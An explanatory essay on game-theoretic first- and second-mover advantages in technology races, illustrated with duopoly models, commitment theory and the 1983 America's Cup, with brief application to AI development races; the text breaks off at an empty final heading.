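# Moving first or second in a race to build a powerful technology

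## What moving first, moving second and waiting mean

In a technology race, two or more sides, usually companies or states, try to get ahead of one another in developing the same technology. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, break such a race into decisions and ask who makes each one first and what the other side knows by then. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied this question in 1934 for markets where one firm can fix its plans before its rivals do. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, applied it to bargaining, deterrence and limited war.

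The side that is ahead in a race often wants to move first, but not always. If it will win as long as nothing much changes, it has a reason to let the other side choose and then respond. This is why the leading boat in a two-boat race copies the turns of the boat behind. Much confusion about races comes from treating being ahead and moving first as the same thing.

A leader is ahead in the race, and a follower is behind. A first mover commits first, and a second mover chooses after seeing that commitment, so a leader can be the second mover. Economics texts in Stackelberg's tradition blur this distinction by calling whichever firm chooses first "the leader", even when the two firms are otherwise equal. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) finds that the "follower" often does better than the "leader", but there the words refer only to the order of choosing. The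 firm that sets its output first reveals what it knows about demand, and the second firm uses that information to earn more.

Moving second also means seeing the first move accurately before choosing, not just choosing later. If one company decides on Monday and its rival decides on Tuesday without knowing this, then in game theory they chose at the same time. In the model of *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

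### One game in three orders

Suppose company A is ahead of company B in making some device, and each must pick a design for its next model. One design is established. The other is new and costs more to develop, but may win over customers. The table gives each company's payoff, a number from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for how good the outcome is for that company. The payoffs come from a game in *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games* (McAdams, 2011), and the story about the two companies is only there to make them easier to follow.

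| | B picks established | B picks new |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks established** | A gets 4, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A picks new** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |

A prefers that both stay with the established design, since its lead then carries over. A fears the outcome where only B has the new design. If both pay to develop the new design, neither does well, and B does worse than A because it has less money.

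A side's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other side's choice. A's best response is always to match B. If B chooses established, A gets 4 from established and 3 from new. If B chooses new, A gets 2 from new and 1 from established. B's best response is always to choose differently from A.

Let them choose at the same time. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. No cell of the table qualifies, because in every cell either A wants to match or B wants to get away. The only equilibrium has both companies choosing at random. With these numbers each in effect tosses a fair coin, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each company can expect 2.5. (The exact figure depends on reading ranks as amounts. McAdams proves, though, that when a two-by-two game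 has only a random equilibrium, each side's expected payoff falls between its second-worst and second-best outcomes, so each company would rank the three orders the same way under any numbers that kept the same ranking.)

If A chooses first and B sees the choice, A can work out what to do by backward induction, which means starting from the last choice and reasoning back to the first. If A picks the established design, B will pick the new one, and A gets 1. If A picks the new design, B will stay with the established one, and A gets 3, so A picks the new design.

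If B goes first, A will copy whatever B does, so B is choosing between sharing the established design, worth 3 to B, and sharing the new one, worth 1. B picks the established design and A follows.

| Order | What they pick | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A new, B established | 3 | 2 |
| B first | Both established | 4 | 3 |
| Both at once | Each at random | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both companies do best here if the follower, B, moves first and the leader moves second, so they would agree on the order.

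### Three claims that share a name

In the ordinary sense, a side has a second-mover advantage when it does better by choosing after its rival than before it. In this game, A has one (it gets 4 by choosing second and 3 by choosing first), but B does not (it gets 2 by choosing second and 3 by choosing first). People also use the phrase for three other claims, and one of these can be true when another is false.

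One claim is that the second mover earns more than the first. This compares two different companies, so it makes sense only if their payoffs are in the same units, say millions of dollars. In that case, the claim is true when B goes first and false when A does. When A goes first, it earns $3 million to B's $2 million, but it would have earned $1 million more by waiting. If the two companies are identical, each earns what the other would earn in the same position, so economists who study identical firms can compare a company either with its rival or with itself in the other position. In a race where one company is ahead, the companies are not identical, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

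A different claim is that moving second beats moving at the same time. This compares the same side's results in the two cases, and the difference is the value of seeing the rival's choice. Moving second rather than at the same time raises A's result from 2.5 to 4 but lowers B's from 2.5 to 2. The extra information hurts B because A knows that B will see its choice, and so chooses differently.

Moving first is worse than moving at the same time if a side loses by letting its rival see its choice. That is false for both companies in this game, since each gets 3 by going first and only 2.5 by moving at the same time. So A would most like to go second, but would still rather go first than move at the same time as B. An adviser who had heard only that A has a second-mover advantage might tell it to wait in every case. If B is waiting too, that advice leaves A worse off than going first.

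Other games combine the claims differently. In a penalty kick all three are true, because the kicker and the goalkeeper each want to see which way the other goes, and neither wants to reveal their own choice. Schelling states that in games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving first can never be an advantage between rational players with full information. It can be an advantage when the sides also share some interests.

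In the standard model of price-setting, two identical firms selling similar goods both earn more if they set prices in turn than if they choose at the same time. The first firm sets a higher price than it otherwise would, because its rival will then raise its own price too. The rival earns the most because it slightly undercuts the first firm. But Amir and Stepanova show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that a firm whose costs are far enough below its rival's has a first-mover advantage instead.

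Sometimes going second brings no gain. McAdams imagines the US Department of Energy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, each funding either batteries or solar power. The department would rather fund batteries whatever DARPA does, but it cares most that DARPA funds solar. DARPA wants to fund whatever the department funds, and likes it best when both fund batteries. If they choose at the same time, both fund batteries, which is the department's second-worst outcome. If the department could commit first, it would pick solar, DARPA would follow, and the department would get its second-best outcome.

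A side can move first only if its rival has not yet committed, so the department cannot make itself first on its own. In the example, an agency commits early by asking Congress for money this year instead of next. If DARPA also asks this year, both choose at the same time and the department loses its advantage.

Similarly, waiting does not in itself make a side second, because it only postpones that side's choice. A side that waits becomes the second mover if its rival acts in the meantime, but if the rival also waits, neither has seen the other's choice. In McAdams's model, two players who both want to go second end up choosing at the same time, and the delay does them no harm because their payoffs do not depend on when they act. In a real race, delay can be harmful. Rivals who both want to be first may act sooner than they would like (preemption), and rivals who both want to be second may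 keep waiting even as their losses from delay grow (a waiting game).

### Unconditional and conditional moves

So far "moving" has meant picking an option. A side can also make what Schelling calls a strategic move before its rival picks anything. It changes what the rival expects it to do, which influences the rival's choice in its own favour.

An unconditional move is an action or commitment that does not depend on what the rival does. Schelling treats the power to commit oneself as equivalent to having the first move. Some of his examples are everyday ones, such as the person who escapes an unwelcome invitation by arranging a prior engagement, or the smoker who takes a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. According to the course notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment works only if the rival can observe it and the one who makes it cannot reverse it. Their example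 is the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and one of them removes the steering wheel. Even then, that driver wins only if the other decides to swerve.

A conditional move, which can be a threat or a promise, commits a player to respond in a set way to a rival's choice. The economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff developed the idea in their book *Thinking Strategically* (1991). The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship*, which builds on their work, describes a threat as a response rule: if you do this, I will do that. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, adds that both threats and promises can deter a rival from acting or compel it to act.

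In an example from Schelling, one player chooses first and can count on a payoff of 2, leaving the second player with 1. The second player then threatens to do something that leaves both with 0 unless the first makes the opposite choice. If the first player believes the threat, the choice is now between 0 and 1, and the first player gives way. But the threat is hard to believe, because both players know that if the first ignored it, the second would rather take the 1 than carry it out. This is also how a threat differs from a warning, which only points out what one would want to do anyway.

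Schelling calls a threat "a commitment to a strategy for second move". The threatener has to make the threat before the rival chooses, but acts only after the rival has chosen. So a side can commit early and still be the second mover when it acts. A threat works only if the rival has to act first or can be made to promise in advance what it will do.

A side bears the burden of an unconditional move whether or not the rival reacts to it. With a threat or a promise, the burden depends on what the rival does. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, but if a promise works, the side that made it usually has to give something up to keep it. This can make threats attractive, but *Brinkmanship* warns that a threat may fail, or the threatened harm may happen by accident, so a sensible player uses the smallest threat that will work.

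### The moves in a technology race

Each side in a technology race can be first to invest, build, deploy, copy or stop, but not first in the race as a whole. Being first can help with one of these actions and hurt with another. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the main reasons for and against moving first for companies developing AI.

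Investing means committing money, equipment and people. Investing first can be a big advantage if these inputs are scarce, because a company that secures hardware, data or research talent early leaves less for the others. But that company also spends its money before anyone knows which approach will work.

Building means turning the investment into a working technology. The first builder pays to try approaches that fail. Later builders can use that research without paying for it, and they already know that the technology can work.

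Deploying a technology means putting it into use or on sale. The first to deploy may win users who then find it hard to switch. Those who deploy later know more about the market and what regulators will allow, and they can study a finished product.

Copying means matching what a rival has already done. Only a second mover can copy, but that side may well be ahead in the race.

Stopping means pausing or giving up some part of the work. Whoever stops first accepts the disadvantages of stopping before knowing whether the rival will stop too.

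One company may therefore have good reasons to be the first to invest and the third to deploy. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage in most of their analysis, but they say that AI may not have one. They also doubt that the race must have a finishing line. It may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no final prize, and then the value of any early move depends on how long the lead it gives will last.

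Do the companies and states that lead in advanced AI gain by making early unconditional moves, such as committing to build or deploy it regardless of what their rivals do? Can those behind them safely wait, watch and copy? The order of moves alone doesn't answer either question. The answers also depend on whether the rival would change course, how cheaply it could catch up, how long a lead lasts, and whether a disaster caused by one side would also harm the other.

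## Why the leading boat in the America's Cup copies the boat behind

The America's Cup is a sailing trophy that two boats contest over a series of races. In 1983 Dennis Conner skippered Liberty for the New York Yacht Club, which had a 132-year winning streak. John Bertrand skippered the challenger, Australia II. The first boat to win four races would take the Cup, and after four races Liberty led three to one.

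Dixit and Nalebuff (2010), in *El arte de la estrategia*, the Spanish edition of *The Art of Strategy*, use the fifth race to show how a leader can lose by not copying the boat behind. Australia II crossed the starting line too early and had to restart, which put Liberty 37 seconds ahead. Bertrand then took Australia II to the left side of the course, hoping for a favourable wind shift, while Conner kept Liberty on the right. The wind shifted five degrees in Bertrand's favour, and Australia II won by 1 minute 47 seconds. It then won the next two races and the Cup.

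Critics blamed Conner for not going left as well. If he had, the same wind shift would have helped both boats, and Liberty could have kept its lead. Sailors call copying the boat behind "covering". Dixit and Nalebuff note that the leader usually does this even when the other boat is clearly making a mistake. A win by one second counts as much as a win by ten minutes, so the leader has good reason not to risk its lead for a bigger margin.

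### A lead of two lengths

A simple model shows how much the order of choosing matters. The leader is 2 boat lengths ahead with one leg to go. Each boat picks the left or right side of the course. The wind then favours one side, with equal probability for each, and any boat on that side gains 3 lengths.

If both boats pick the same side, the wind affects them equally and the leader is certain to win, by 2 lengths. If they pick different sides, the leader has a 1/2 chance of winning. The wind is equally likely to favour the leader, who then wins by 5 lengths, or the follower, who then wins by 1.

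| Order of choosing | What they pick | Leader's chance of winning | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader first | Different sides | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both at once | Each at random | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Follower first | The same side | 1 | 0 |

When the leader chooses first, the follower takes the other side, because staying behind the leader means certain defeat. The leader then has a 1/2 chance of winning. When both choose at once, the only equilibrium is again for each to toss a coin. They end up on the same side half the time, so the leader's chance of winning is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. When the follower chooses first, the leader copies the choice and wins.

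Both boats would therefore like to choose second, as in Schelling's games of pure conflict. But the leader can wait longer, because it wins if neither boat does anything different. The follower eventually has to break away, which lets the leader respond.

Covering, which means copying the follower's choice of side, keeps the leader's average margin the same but removes the variation that gives the follower its only chance to win. If both boats take the same side, the leader always finishes 2 lengths ahead. If they take different sides, the leader is equally likely to finish 5 ahead or 1 behind, which also averages 2 ahead.

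Suppose next that the leader prefers the right because the wind will favour that side four times in five, but the follower goes left. If the leader stays right, it wins 80% of the time, and its average margin is 3.8 lengths. If it follows the other boat left, its average margin falls to 2 lengths, but it wins every time. A leader who cares only about winning should therefore go left too, even though it will probably finish the course more slowly that way.

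Covering is also worth most when the uncertainty is large compared with the lead. If the favoured side gained only 1 length, the leader would win wherever it went and could ignore the boat behind.

### A faster boat behind

Tom Blackaller did not think tactics lost the Cup. He had skippered Defender, one of the American boats that Liberty beat for the right to race Australia II. In Sports Illustrated's *Why We Lost the America's Cup* in March 1984, he argued that the Australians had the better boat and dismissed as "total bunk" the charge that Conner lost the Cup by failing to cover in the sixth and seventh races.

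Blackaller thought Conner was lucky to get as far as a seventh race. Australia II was leading the first race when its steering gear broke, and it lost by only 1 minute 10 seconds. In the second race its mainsail tore at the top, and it lost by 1 minute 33 seconds. It was winning the third easily when the time limit ran out, and it then won the rerun. Conner sailed the fourth race perfectly, with every wind shift going his way, and won by 43 seconds. On this view, Liberty's 3–1 lead could easily have been 4–0 to Australia II.

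Blackaller's defence of Conner does not cover the fifth race. Whidden, one of Liberty's crew, says in *America's Cup 1983* that part of the rigging that supported the mast broke in that race, in conditions that otherwise suited the boat best. Dixit and Nalebuff leave this out. The damage and Conner's choice of side could both have contributed to the loss, but if the damage slowed Liberty enough, following Bertrand to the left would not have saved the race.

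In the model, speed matters because a leader that expects to be overtaken needs luck, just as a follower does. If the boat behind is fast enough to gain 3 lengths over the leg, whichever side it picks, a leader that copies it always loses its 2-length lead and finishes 1 length behind. If the leader goes to the other side instead, it has a 1/2 chance that the wind favours it by 3 lengths, in which case it still wins by 2.

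Conner faced a similar problem in the seventh race. By Blackaller's figures, Liberty was 57 seconds ahead at the start of the second-to-last leg, which was 4½ miles with the wind behind the boats. Within a few hundred yards it had lost a third of that lead. Conner tried to stay ahead by changing direction to catch shifts in the wind, but Australia II rounded the next mark 21 seconds ahead.

The Australian National Maritime Museum gives a different reason for at least one of those turns. It says Conner turned to cover Australia II and sailed into lighter wind, then lost more ground by making extra turns to stay close. If so, he did cover on that leg, and it made things worse. Australia II was faster there in both accounts, and that alone undermines the claim that covering would have saved him.

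The boats had now swapped places, so Bertrand was protecting a lead on the final leg. Conner turned 47 times by Blackaller's count, hoping the Australians would make a mistake. According to the museum, Australia II first copied him closely and then less closely, because every turn slowed it down. Australia II won by 41 seconds. Even a leader with a fast boat has to decide whether copying each turn is worth the distance it loses.

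### Testing the tactic on more races

The 1983 races are poor evidence because nobody can rerun the fifth race with Liberty on the left to see whether the result would change. In *When the Leader Follows*, Ross and Sharapov (2015) instead studied many head-to-head races from the 2011–12 America's Cup World Series, in which instruments recorded the boats' movements many times a second. They used 79 races, according to a summary in the Working Capital Review.

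They asked whether a leader is more likely to stay ahead when it copies the follower. Boats cannot sail straight into the wind, so they have to zigzag towards it. On these upwind legs, an observer can see whether the leader turns when the boat behind turns or keeps to its own course.

Leaders who copied stayed ahead more often under most conditions, and copying helped more when conditions were more changeable. The model predicts this, since in a steady wind there is little luck to protect against. Copying became unreliable when the boats were very close, because a lead of half a length may not survive one slow turn.

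Copying works only if the leader is not significantly slower, according to an account of the study from Imperial College London, where both researchers worked. The account also warns against copying when absolute performance is the goal. *When the Leader follows* (2016), a blog post on the same research, similarly says that copying protects the leader's position but may lower its performance.

These were real races, not a controlled experiment. The crews chose when to copy, and a crew that copies well may also be better at other things. Still, the results agree with the reasoning behind the tactic, including in the cases where, by that reasoning, copying should fail.

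Sailors still weigh the same drawbacks in today's much faster Cup boats, which rise out of the water on underwater wings. According to Sailing World's *America's Cup Race Tactics in AC75s*, leaders avoid engaging with the boat behind in strong wind or rough seas, when clean sailing and few turns matter most. When the wind is more variable, they stay close to their rival even if this means extra turns.

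A third boat makes covering harder because, as Dixit and Nalebuff point out, the leader can copy only one of two followers that go different ways. If the model includes a second follower, also 2 lengths behind, and the followers split, half the time the wind will favour the side the leader didn't choose and the boat there will win. The leader's chance of winning falls from 1 to 1/2, even though it chooses last.

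Sharapov and Ross (2023), in *Whom should a leader imitate?*, used a computer model and a test on data to compare two simple rules for the leader, copying the rival most similar to itself and copying whoever is in second place. Singleton (2015), in *Researchers reveal how the America's Cup teaches businesses about rivalry*, describes an early version of the work, which used World Series races from 2011 to 2013 with a whole fleet of boats.

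Copying the most similar rival worked better when conditions changed rarely and only a little, while copying the boat in second place worked better when changes were frequent and large. This is because a leader can copy a similar rival more accurately, but in changeable conditions the danger may come from a rival doing something quite different. A leader with several rivals can therefore still gain from copying, but it has to choose which threat to leave itself open to.

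### Can a technology leader do the same?

Ross and Sharapov think their results apply to business, and give Apple as an example. Samsung brought out phones with larger screens, and Apple followed, although Steve Jobs had said that nobody would buy them. The Working Capital Review adds the opposite example of Nokia, which led the phone market, did not copy Apple's first phones and soon lost its position. These examples show what covering would look like in business, but they are not evidence that it works, because Apple and Nokia differed in many other ways.

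A better test is whether a technology race meets the conditions that make covering work. In a boat race, only rank counts, the leader can see the rival's moves and copy them quickly, the leader is usually not much slower, and there is only one rival.

Dixit and Nalebuff distinguish two ways of moving second. A boat has to copy its rival at once, before anyone knows whether the move was a good one. A company can often wait to see whether a rival's idea works and copy only the successes, because rank rarely counts for everything in business. The company in second place still has customers, and the company in first place earns more if its product is better. Procter & Gamble won back its dominant position in nappies by adopting the resealable tape that Kimberly-Clark had introduced.

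The leader can wait for the result only if its lead is big enough. In the model, suppose the favoured side gains its 3 lengths steadily over the leg, and the leader can cross to that side without losing distance. The leader can then watch the follower's gamble and still stay in front, as long as it crosses in the first two-thirds of the leg, before the follower has gained 2 lengths. A large lead therefore gives the leader time to learn. Britain's navy used its lead in shipbuilding this way when rivals tried new types of warship in the nineteenth century.

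Some technology races may be closer to a boat race, because the winner might gain a lead so large that the follower can no longer contest it. Rank would then matter far more than the quality of anyone's product. That makes covering, or copying the follower's moves, more attractive, but it also makes copying the follower's mistakes more dangerous. When a leading boat follows its rival into poor wind, both crews lose a few minutes. If a follower drops its safety tests to save time and the leader does the same to stay ahead, the leader protects its rank but makes a disaster more likely.

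A bigger problem is that the leader has to see what its rival is doing in order to copy it. Conner could see every turn Bertrand made, but the Cup was also a contest to design a faster boat, and he could see very little of the other team's design work. Australia II's designer, Ben Lexcen, had given it a winged keel. The teams tested their boats separately, which Blackaller says is why the Americans never knew how good Australia II was. In July 1983 the New York Yacht Club's committee was still trying to have the keel ruled illegal. It failed, and the races started in September, which left no time to develop a similar boat.

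Leaders and followers also took different attitudes to risk in the design contest. Blackaller blames American caution partly on the 1974 failure of Mariner, a radical boat that turned out to be very slow. After that, American designers kept to conventional shapes, which went on winning. Alan Bond, who paid for Australia II, believed that he could not win without something special. Blackaller had heard that Bond spent $1.5 million on the design alone, compared with $180,000 for designing and testing Defender. Conner's group spent far more, an estimated $5.5 million, but produced a boat much like the one that had won in 1980. The Americans played safe but could not cover the Australians' move, so they could not respond when the gamble succeeded.

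Secrecy can hurt the leader in another way. Before the Cup, Blackaller's group asked for practice races against Conner's boats. Conner refused because he thought his rivals would learn more from him than he would from them. Blackaller believes a race in March 1983 would have shown how slow Liberty was with the wind behind it, while there was still time to improve the boat.

Companies developing a technology face the same difficulty because they can see a rival's finished product, and often its prices, but not the research that will lead to the next product. A leader may therefore be able to copy a rival when deploying products but have to guess when investing in research.

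Copying also takes longer in a technology race. A crew can begin a turn within moments of seeing its rival do so. A company can change a price almost as fast, but as Imperial College London notes, developing a technology takes time. The leader's total delay is the detection lag before it learns what its rival has done plus the time it then needs to do the same. If the rival's new approach would overtake the leader within that time, the leader cannot rely on covering. It has to work on some of the alternatives before it knows whether any rival will choose them.

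People can also easily mistake being ahead for being fast. A company may lead because it started early, while a follower with more money or better researchers gains on it every month. The leader is then in the position of Liberty in the seventh race. Copying everything the follower does will not keep the leader in front, and a risky new approach may be its best chance.

A leading company also usually has more than one rival. When several companies try several approaches, the leader can spread its effort across all of them, which a boat cannot do, but each approach then gets less. If it picks only some, Sharapov and Ross's results suggest watching the company in second place when the technology is changing fast, though an unfamiliar company may still come up with the approach that works.

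A technology race also differs from a boat race in that the follower can gain by copying. A company that copies the leader can skip the failed experiments and catch up, in AI often within months, whereas a boat that copies the one in front stays behind it. Suppose that copying lets the follower in the model gain 1 length on every leg. After two legs the leader has no lead left, even if it never makes a mistake. A technology leader therefore has to keep making new moves of its own as well as matching its rival's, and each new move gives the follower something else to copy.

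Unlike a crew, a company in an open-ended race also doesn't know how far away the finish is when it decides whether to keep building its lead or start protecting it. Covering, or copying the boat behind, suits the end of a contest, which is why a politician who is ahead in the polls avoids risks just before an election. Over a longer period, small chances of failure add up. A leader with a 90% chance of holding its position through each leg has only a 35% chance of holding it through ten.

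## When committing first changes what the rival does

A boat that is ahead gains by choosing second because it can copy its rival. In other contests, a side gains by choosing first because the rival then responds in a way that helps the first side. For instance, a company that builds a large factory first may lead its rival to build a small one.

When two sides choose at the same time, each has to treat the other's choice as fixed. A side that moves first can account for how its rival will respond, so its best option may be one that would be a mistake if the rival's choice were fixed.

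The first mover's best choice depends on how its rival will react. Two firms' actions are strategic substitutes if each firm wants to do less when the other does more, and strategic complements if each wants to do more. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) traces the difference to marginal profit, the extra profit from doing a little more. One firm's aggressive play lowers its rival's marginal profit when their actions are substitutes and raises it when they are complements.

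### Two firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. Firm 1 makes q1 units, firm 2 makes q2, and the price is 1 − q1 − q2, so every extra unit lowers the price for both. Firm 1's profit is q1(1 − q1 − q2), which is highest when q1 = (1 − q2)/2. Firm 1 cuts its output by half a unit for every unit firm 2 adds, and firm 2 responds to firm 1 in the same way, so the quantities are strategic substitutes.

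If they choose at the same time, each makes 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

If firm 1 goes first, it knows that firm 2 will make (1 − q1)/2. Firm 1's profit is then q1(1 − q1)/2, which is highest when q1 = 1/2. Firm 2 responds by making 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4. Firm 1 earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16.

All of firm 1's gain comes from firm 2's reaction. If firm 2 had kept making 1/3, the price would have dropped to 1/6 and firm 1 would have earned 1/12, less than it earns when both firms choose at the same time.

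### Two firms choose prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, again with no production costs, and choose prices instead. Firm 1 sells 1 − p1 + p2/2 units, so it sells less when it raises its own price and more when firm 2 raises its price. Firm 1's best price is 1/2 + p2/4, which rises with firm 2's price, so the prices are strategic complements.

If the two firms choose their prices at the same time, both charge 2/3 and each earns about 0.444. If firm 1 chooses first, it charges about 0.714 to get firm 2 to raise its price, and firm 2 charges about 0.679.

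| | Profit when choosing quantities | Profit when choosing prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Going first | 0.125 | 0.446 |
| Going second | 0.063 | 0.460 |

Going first is better than choosing at the same time in both games, but in the price game going second is better still. Firm 2 could match firm 1's price, and then both would earn 0.459. It earns slightly more by undercutting, which takes some of firm 1's customers and lowers firm 1's profit to 0.446.

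Gal-Or proved a general version of this in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985). If the two players are identical, the first mover earns more than the second when best responses slope down, as with quantities here, and less when they slope up, as with prices. Von Stengel (2003), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, adds that under fairly general conditions the second mover earns either more than the first mover or less than it would have earned if both had chosen at the same time. Two identical firms therefore either both want to go first or both want to go second.

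Bulow and colleagues point out that quantities can also be complements if demand has a different shape, so a firm has to know how its rival will react and can't infer it from the kind of decision. Whether early investment helps also depends on the rival's reaction. A firm that invests early to cut its costs gains if its rival then produces less. If the firms compete on price, the investment may instead lead both to cut their prices, and the firm may do better to invest less.

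### Who goes first when firms choose their timing

In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky asked what happens if firms decide for themselves when to act. In one of their models, each firm first announces whether it will act early or late, then keeps to it. If both announce the same period, they act at the same time.

When firms choose quantities, acting early is more profitable whatever the rival announces. It earns a profit of 1/9 instead of 1/16 if the rival is early, and 1/8 instead of 1/9 if the rival is late. Both firms therefore act early, and neither gets the advantage of going first. When firms choose prices, each wants to be late if its rival is early, and early if its rival is late. One firm ends up going first, though both would prefer to go second.

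*Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) confirms that when firms compete on quantity, choosing at the same time is the usual result across many kinds of demand and cost, though one firm goes first under some more restrictive conditions. However, when Fonseca, Müller and Normann ran the quantity game as an experiment in *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2005), a substantial proportion of participants chose to act late.

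Hamilton and Slutsky's other model has no announcements. A firm that acts early has to choose its quantity without knowing whether its rival is acting early too. This makes going first risky, because if both firms each produce 1/2, expecting the other to wait, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

### When one side is stronger

In a race, one side is usually stronger than the other, and the two can respond differently to the same action: one may do more of it when its rival does more (a strategic complement), while the other does less (a strategic substitute). *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) extends Hamilton and Slutsky's approach to such contests, in which a player's best response can rise over some range of the rival's action and fall over another.

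Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth $100 million. Both spend money on research, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total research, but a dollar buys the leader twice as much research as it buys the follower. The table shows the outcome for each order of moves, in millions of dollars. The last two columns give the expected prize minus the spending.

| Order | Leader spends | Follower spends | Leader gets | Follower gets |
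|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Leader first | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Follower first | 18.8 | 12.5 | 56.3 | 12.5 |

If the leader goes first, it spends so much that the follower gives up. This is better for the leader than if both choose at the same time, but the leader does better still if the follower goes first and spends little, because it can then save money and still win three times in four. The follower prefers this order too, since the leader spends less when the follower does. If they could announce their timing, the follower would act early and the leader late.

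A leader who could deter its rival from racing by committing first might still prefer to wait. This depends on the prize being worth the same in every case, the follower's spending being visible, and the follower being unable to spend more later.

### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment works only if the rival sees and believes it, and the side that made it cannot reverse it. If firm 1 could change its mind, its advantage in the quantity game would disappear. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1 would like to cut its own output from 1/2 to 3/8, which would raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141. If firm 2 expects this cut, it has no reason to limit its output to 1/4. So firm 1 needs to have already spent the money or signed contracts it cannot escape.

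Committing to do more is often easier than committing to do less. Romano and Yildirim (2005) study players who can add to an early choice but cannot reduce it. In one of their cases, two firms make products that customers use together, and the first mover wants to produce more than it would if both chose at once. Its early output is a credible commitment because the firm cannot undo it.

The follower in the research contest has the opposite problem. It wants the leader to believe that it will spend only $12.5 million. But if the leader responds by spending $18.8 million, the follower does best by spending about $23.7 million in total. Having already spent $12.5 million doesn't stop it from spending the rest, so the leader has no reason to spend less. A company that promises to slow down AI development for safety has a similar problem.

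Sometimes a company can commit only partly, for example to a range of spending instead of an exact amount. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) find in *The Limits of Limited Commitment* that if the first mover's options divide into ranges that don't overlap, its payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and what it would get if both chose at the same time. Otherwise, it can do worse than if both had chosen at the same time.

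### When the rival cannot see clearly

Rivals in a technology race rarely see each other's decisions perfectly. Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* concludes that even slight noise removes the first mover's advantage. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) explains his reasoning with a small version of the quantity game, in which the first firm picks a large or medium output and the second picks a small or medium one.

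| | Second picks small | Second picks medium |
|---|---|---|
| **First picks large** | First gets 2, second gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| **First picks medium** | First gets 3, second gets 0 | Both get 1 |

If the second firm sees the first firm's choice, it picks small when the first firm picks large, and medium when the first firm picks medium. The first firm therefore picks large and gets 2.

Now suppose the second firm gets a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If it is certain that the first firm will pick large, it will treat a report of "medium" as an error and pick small anyway. But then the first firm can switch to medium and get 3, so the two firms cannot settle on large and small. If neither firm chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for both to pick medium, as if they had chosen at the same time, because the second firm already knows what the first will do and ignores the report.

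In reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that this depends on ruling out random choices. There is also an equilibrium in which the first firm picks large 99% of the time and medium 1% of the time. A report of "medium" is then equally likely to be true or false, so the second firm has some reason to take it seriously. It responds to that report by picking medium about half the time, just often enough to make the first firm indifferent between large and medium. The first firm gets 1.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. The paper also gives a theory of why rational players would choose this equilibrium over the others.

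Oechssler and Schlag asked which equilibrium the firms would reach by learning. Most of the learning processes they studied can lead to both firms picking medium, and in typical cases this is the only long-run outcome. The one process that always preserves the first mover's advantage requires the firms to know more than Oechssler and Schlag consider realistic.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, got a different result when they had students play a similar game for money, with a new partner each round. The second mover's information was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. With a 1% error rate, 13 of 20 first movers made the committing move in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with a 10% error rate, 9 of 11 first movers made the committing move in each of the last three rounds.

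This happened because most second movers believed the information they received and responded to it, and the first movers learned to expect this. The result supports van Damme and Hurkens's prediction more than Bagwell's, but the students had only two options and knew exactly how often the information was wrong. Huck and Müller thought that with more options the results might fall somewhere in between.

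Small errors in observing a commitment need not eliminate its effect with more than two players either. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that such errors can rule out some outcomes but usually leave at least one close to what would happen without them.

Observing the first mover may be costly as well as noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small observation cost can leave both sides with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. The logic is like Bagwell's. A second mover that is sure what it will see has no reason to incur that cost, and a first mover that expects nobody to look has no reason to keep its commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

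The effect of committing first may depend on what the rival can observe. Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, find that commitment loses all its value in contests where the second mover would have to pay to see how much effort the first has made. It keeps its value if the second mover can pay to see how effective that effort was. Results depend partly on luck, so a rival that has correctly guessed the other side's budget can still learn something from seeing its results. This suggests that in a technology race, a working product may influence a rival more than an announcement of planned spending.

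### When a visible choice only helps the rival

The two-boat model is a game of pure conflict, so even a visible, believable and irreversible commitment to one side of the course only lets the follower see which side to avoid. But in the quantity game, both firms lose if they produce too much between them, so the second firm has its own reason to produce less.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a side never does worse by committing first to a random choice than by choosing at the same time as its rival, provided the rival learns the odds but not the result. If the leading boat could commit to choosing by coin toss and hide the result, it would keep the 3/4 chance of winning that it has when both boats choose at once.

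## When rivals rush to be first and when each waits for the other

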